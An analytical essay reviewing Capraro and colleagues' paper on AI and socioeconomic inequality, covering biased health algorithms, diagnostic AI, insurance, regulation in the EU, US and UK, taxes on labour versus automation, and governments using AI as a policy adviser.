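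Decisions based on medical data can reproduce existing inequalities. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the best-known case, an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers had used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Nakagomi (2026) explains in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* that Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients because of unequal access and spending.

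Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one receives $8,000 of treatment a year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, receives $5,000. An algorithm that offers extra care to everyone with expected costs above $6,000 will exclude the second patient. Its cost predictions may be perfectly accurate, so testing their accuracy would not reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues removed the racial bias by making the algorithm predict health instead of cost.

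That remedy would not help where the data leave people out. Nakagomi cites a study in which AI models for diagnosing skin conditions did substantially worse on darker skin, largely because developers had trained them mostly on images of lighter skin. The developers had chosen the right thing to predict but needed more varied training images. Even known faults can go uncorrected for years. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, miss dangerously low levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and manufacturers did not correct this for well over a decade after researchers documented it.

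### From accurate advice to better care

Good advice from AI does not always improve a doctor's decisions. Capraro et al. cite a radiology study in which AI did not reliably help experts and led some to misdiagnose cases they would otherwise have got right. They infer that the gains might be greater for nurses, medical technicians and administrators. This fits their idea of inverse skill bias, but the inference is weak because a result about experts does not show that anyone else would do better. A nurse with less training in reading scans might find it even harder to notice when the AI is wrong.

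AI systems working alone can now outperform doctors, at least in simulations. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

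This result far exceeds what Capraro et al. expected in 2024, when GPT-4 performed poorly on complex diagnoses. It is strong evidence about diagnosis but little evidence about equal access. Each simulated case starts with a patient who has already reached a doctor, and any test the system orders gets done. Real patients may live far from a clinic, be unable to pay for a scan, or describe their symptoms in a language the system handles poorly. A correct diagnosis also helps them little if they cannot afford treatment. Nakagomi notes that much of the evidence on AI and health inequity measures intermediate results such as diagnostic accuracy, not people's health.

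The use of AI in insurance could make access to healthcare worse. Insurers mostly estimate risk for whole populations, so healthy customers help to pay for sick ones. Suppose ten people each pay $5,000 a year because their insurer cannot tell who will fall ill. If AI can use medical records and past claims to identify the two most likely to, the insurer could charge those two $12,000 and keep the others at $5,000. Competition might bring the others' premiums down, but the two would still pay more or lose their cover. Capraro and colleagues also suggest that better predictions could help insurers reach people who now have no insurance. The danger is greater where the law lets insurers base premiums on health.

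### Unequal knowledge of AI

A patient who does not know that an algorithm helped decide her care has no reason to question the result. Wang, Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in AI Awareness*, studied awareness of AI in a survey of 10,087 US adults and found that people with more education or income were better at recognising AI in everyday products, more familiar with it and more likely to use it. People who felt well informed about AI were also better at recognising it, and this mattered more than whether they used it.

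Ford and Ford note that the study's data are from 2022, which makes them of little use for understanding chatbots, and that its measure of AI use had no option for people who never used it. They think the direction of the results may be right even if the estimates are not. A Rutgers University survey of nearly 4,800 Americans in late 2024 supports this view. Price (2025) reports in *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.* that 29% of people with graduate degrees had a high level of knowledge about AI, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. The figures were 27% for people earning over $100,000 and 19% for those earning under $25,000.

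These gaps in knowledge are small compared with the gap in use. In the Census survey that Ford and Ford analysed, 80% of people with graduate degrees reported AI use in their household, against 42% of people who had not attended college. Poor access does not explain all of this gap. About a third of the non-users who gave a clear answer said they had opted out of AI, so cheaper devices and faster connections would probably not persuade them to use it.

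## What the paper asks of governments

Capraro and colleagues compare how the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had approached AI by early 2024. They conclude that all three paid too little attention to socioeconomic inequality, and they recommend six policies. However, most of the strengths and weaknesses they list concern innovation, legal certainty and individual rights, so readers have to work out for themselves how each approach affects inequality.

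### Three approaches to regulation

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses and leaves low-risk uses mostly unregulated. Capraro and colleagues support its focus on systems that most affect people's rights and safety, and its requirement to explain how high-risk systems reach decisions. They worry that its broad definitions leave developers unsure which rules apply, and that its strict rules could put European firms at a disadvantage.

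The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to VdA, another law firm, it delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and for those built into products until 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone demands she considers excessive. The delay itself matters for inequality because the high-risk uses include hiring, marking students' work and pricing health insurance.

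The United States had a mix of federal and state initiatives. Capraro and colleagues thought this made regulation flexible and friendly to innovation, but left companies with inconsistent rules and might be slow to address privacy and bias. They saw President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a step towards a more coherent policy. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

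The UK government's 2023 White Paper set out non-binding principles, such as fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. Capraro and colleagues note that this approach favours innovation, but that critics think it neglects the government's own use of AI in areas such as healthcare and education. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, led a coalition that called for a specialist regulator and public consultation before the government uses new automated tools. This criticism is the most relevant to inequality, since people on low incomes often depend most on public services. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

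### Taxing labour and software

The first recommendation is to set the same marginal tax rate on hiring and training workers as on investing in equipment and software. If taxes make automation artificially cheap, firms will replace some workers even where a machine is no better at the job. Removing that tax advantage should keep more people in work and give labour a larger share of national income.

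The best evidence for the recommendation comes from the United States. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates, which take account of deductions as well as headline rates. They put the rate on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the public benefits that people lose when they find work. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

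Suppose a firm can give a job to a worker who wants $40,000 after tax, or to software that costs $45,000 a year before tax. Of that $45,000, $38,000 pays for replacing the software as it goes out of date, and $7,000 is the return investors require. Without taxes, the worker is cheaper. With a 25.5% tax, the worker costs the firm 40,000 / 0.745 = $53,700. The 5% tax on software applies only to the investors' return, so the software costs 38,000 + 7,000 / 0.95 = $45,400. The firm automates the job, even though doing so uses more resources.

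Equal rates would not necessarily save the job. If the government raised the rate on software to 25.5%, the software would cost $47,400, still less than the worker. If it instead cut the rate on labour to 5%, the worker would cost $42,100 and the firm would hire them, but the government would have to replace a lot of revenue. In the model in Acemoglu and colleagues' tax study, the best rates are 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital, rather than equal, because problems in the job market already hold employment too low. They estimate that these rates would raise employment by 4% without reducing revenue, though the benefit to people would be equivalent to only a 0.38% rise in their consumption.

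US tax law has since moved in the opposite direction. A 2025 law permanently allows firms to deduct the full cost of software and equipment as soon as they buy it. For corporations, this cut the marginal effective tax rate on prepackaged software from 20.2% to 1.8% and on equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The levels are not comparable with those in the 2020 study, which used a different method, but taxes on wages changed much less, so the gap clearly widened.

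The effect on firms' decisions may still be small. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the cost of using prepackaged software fell by only 1.7%, because most of that cost comes from replacing the software. Many firms also pay for generative AI by subscription, and they could deduct those fees immediately even before the new law. They could also immediately deduct spending on staff training, so the imbalance is mainly about wages.

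Some critics think higher taxes on machines would hurt the workers they are meant to help. ITIF (2020), a US technology policy think tank, argued that a similar proposal would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* adds that workers replaced by self-checkouts can do other productive work. In a comment published with the study by Acemoglu and colleagues, the economist Eric Zwick cites research that found employment stayed the same or rose after earlier US tax breaks for equipment. However, in one of those studies, firms that bought more equipment employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, so such tax breaks might widen inequality without reducing the number of jobs. Cutting taxes on labour would avoid much of this dispute, because it would make workers cheaper to employ without making machines more expensive.

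### The other five recommendations

Capraro and colleagues want workers and civil society to have a voice in how AI changes work. Workers who have a say before their employer adopts a tool can press for one that helps them, and for a share of the gains. Capraro and colleagues also propose data unions, which would let people bargain together for payment for their data. One person's data is worth little to a developer, so few people could bargain alone. Even a successful union might win little for each member. If a company paid $5 billion a year to a billion users, each would receive $5. Data unions could matter more for workers with valuable expertise, such as the best support agents, whose chats a company can use to train an assistant for other agents.

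Capraro et al. also want governments to fund research into AI that complements human workers, starting with education, healthcare and the training of craft workers. Their model is DARPA, the US military research agency, which ran competitions to develop self-driving cars and robots. A tool that gives a nurse or an electrician expert information could let them do more valuable work and earn more.

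Governments may have considerable influence over how AI is used in healthcare and education because they pay for so much of both. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) note that US public insurance programmes paid 43% of the nation's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. After Congress introduced incentives and penalties in 2009, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology, but weaker evidence that staff will benefit, since Capraro et al. (2024) treat managing those records as a burden that AI might relieve.

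The fourth recommendation is to train professionals, especially teachers and healthcare workers, in what AI can do, where it fails and what ethical problems it raises. Capraro and colleagues do not explain how this would reduce inequality. Presumably, publicly funded training would help most in schools and hospitals that could not otherwise afford it.

Capraro et al. propose countering misinformation with tools and standards for identifying AI-generated content, public education campaigns, and a task force of policymakers, companies and social scientists. They do not explain how to keep labels from making people doubt true content too. Finally, they recommend bringing AI expertise into government. Expert officials would not reduce inequality directly, but they could help regulators judge which tools deserve public money.

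### Were these policies missing?

Capraro and colleagues introduce their list of policies by claiming that current approaches in the EU, US and UK do not cover them. This claim is too strong even by their own account, because they praise expert bodies that the EU and UK had already set up, as well as AI work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also credit the AI Act with a duty to identify AI-generated content. VdA reports that the EU postponed providers' obligations to mark such content until 2 December 2026. Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, started on the same day, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

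Biden's order also covered more of the list than Capraro et al. acknowledge. It required the Labor Department to consult unions and workers and write guidance for employers on AI. It required a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, and it required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Trump has since revoked the order, so the claim is probably truer of the United States now than when the article appeared.

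Equal taxation and data unions do seem to be missing from all three approaches. But the AI Act is largely a product-safety law, so payroll taxes would be out of place in it. A fairer comparison would have included each government's tax, labour and research policies as well as its AI rules.

### From the 2023 memo to the 2026 list

Much of the list comes from *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, a memo by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) that recommended five policies to the US federal government. Several passages in the 2024 article are almost identical to passages in the memo. The table compares the two lists with the nine policy directions the same economists proposed in February 2026.

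| Policy | 2023 memo | 2024 article | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on workplace surveillance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Funding for human-complementary AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, through grants and prizes |
| AI expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering AI in public healthcare and education | Expert advice on which tools to adopt | Research funding only | Public goals and purchasing |
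| Control over data | No | Data unions | Legal protection for workers' expertise |
| Professional training | No | Yes | No |
| Action against misinformation | No | Yes | No |
| Antitrust enforcement | No | No | Yes |
| Looser occupational licensing | No | No | Yes |

The most regrettable omission from the 2024 list is surveillance. In the memo, Acemoglu and colleagues called for limits on untested AI that monitors workers or helps decide whom to hire and fire, and said that health and safety rules should change "accordingly". The 2024 article kept the sentence about those rules but dropped the limits, so it is no longer clear what the rules should do.

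The addition of licensing is also important. AI might enable nurse practitioners to do more of doctors' work, but they gain little if the law forbids it. Doctors could lose income from the change, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has resisted such reforms for decades. The tax proposal has become a little more modest. The 2026 paper still proposes equating tax rates on labour and machines, but The Hamilton Project's summary of it, *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), proposes bringing them "into closer alignment".

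### Can officials tell which AI helps workers?

The economist Joshua Gans objects that it is very hard to predict how a technology will affect workers. For example, the 2026 paper presents an AI teaching tool as pro-worker because it could make teachers more effective and require new expertise. But the tool could also let more people teach well, which might lower the pay of those who already do. Gans also sees a contradiction in the paper's definition of pro-worker technology, since expanding what workers can do makes their expertise less scarce, which tends to lower its value. He points out that universal schooling made literacy less scarce in the same way, yet nobody considers it bad for workers.

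Capraro and colleagues avoid the contradiction because they do not require AI to make expertise more valuable. However, this means they cannot assume that AI will raise pay. Their proposals also face the problem of prediction.

Gans thinks that economists should first show what the market gets wrong and then choose policies that correct it. The 2026 paper does explain how the market can fail. A profitable firm that pays its workers $3 million a year more than they could earn elsewhere may automate their work to end those payments, even if production becomes $1 million less efficient. The owners gain $2 million, the workers lose $3 million and the economy is $1 million poorer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at such well-paid work. Gans complains that the nine policies have no obvious connection to a market failure. This is fair for several of them, such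 as AI expertise in government, but less fair for tax reform, which addresses a distortion that economists have measured.

Another advantage of tax reform is that officials could equalise rates without judging individual technologies, though they would then tax helpful software too. In their 2020 study, Acemoglu and colleagues suggested an extra tax of about 10% on automation alone if governments could not adopt the best general rates. Lawrence Katz, an economist who commented on the study, was probably right to doubt that tax authorities could tell which investments displace workers, and to expect firms to relabel their assets. Research grants are less demanding because officials can fund several tools, test how each affects pay and employment, and stop supporting the ones that disappoint.

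### AI as a policy adviser

Capraro and colleagues also discuss whether governments could use AI to make policy. Governments might use a model to find patterns in large amounts of data or to simulate a policy's effects before adopting it. The paper calls the ethical and practical concerns "perhaps even prohibitive with the current tools available", meaning the tools of early 2024.

A simulation is useful only if the simulated people behave like real ones. In some of the studies the paper cites, chatbots made choices similar to people's in tests of cooperation, trust and risk. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated how altruistic people are, and underestimated their self-interest and their dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose a town asks 10,000 households to give $50 each to a hardship fund. If a model predicts that half will give and only a quarter do, the fund will have $125,000 instead of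 $250,000. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is not evidence about current models. A government could check a newer model by asking it to predict the results of policy trials that were not in its training data.

Even an AI system that predicts accurately has to be aligned, which means acting in accordance with human values and intentions. Capraro and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has to avoid harm, avoid discrimination and respect different cultures. If avoiding harm were the only goal, developers could recruit whoever was available to rate the chatbot's answers, and train it on those ratings. But the raters might have unrepresentative views about what is immoral, and the chatbot could then treat other groups unfairly. Recruiting a representative sample of one country would help, but the chatbot would still not suit a country with different social groups and different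 ideas about which topics are sensitive. In the worst case, a small group of similar people would decide, on everyone's behalf, the values of a system that advises governments.

Even perfect knowledge of people's values would not settle which policy is right. A new hospital might save many lives but require the demolition of 50 homes. A model designed to maximise total welfare would recommend building it, while one designed not to harm a few people for the benefit of many would not. Neither philosophers nor the public agree on how to resolve such conflicts. Ministers face them too, but voters can demand an explanation from ministers and remove those they disagree with.

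Most policymakers also lack the skills to check a chatbot for biases, so they would have to rely on someone else. Capraro and colleagues propose a dedicated office that would regularly evaluate chatbots against legal requirements and tell companies when those requirements change. But AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to run such an office. Acemoglu and colleagues partly addressed this problem in the 2023 memo by calling for the experts who advise government on new tools to be independent of technology companies, though they admitted that it is hard to compete with private salaries. The 2024 article does not repeat this condition.

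Capraro and colleagues end the discussion by asking whether governments should use AI in this way even if all these problems were solved, but do not answer. The answer depends a lot on whether the AI gives advice or in effect makes the decision. An official who asks a model what a tax cut would cost can compare its answer with other estimates, and is still responsible for the choice. If ministers adopt whatever a model recommends because they cannot find a fault in its reasoning, votes will count for less, and poor people have few other ways to influence policy.
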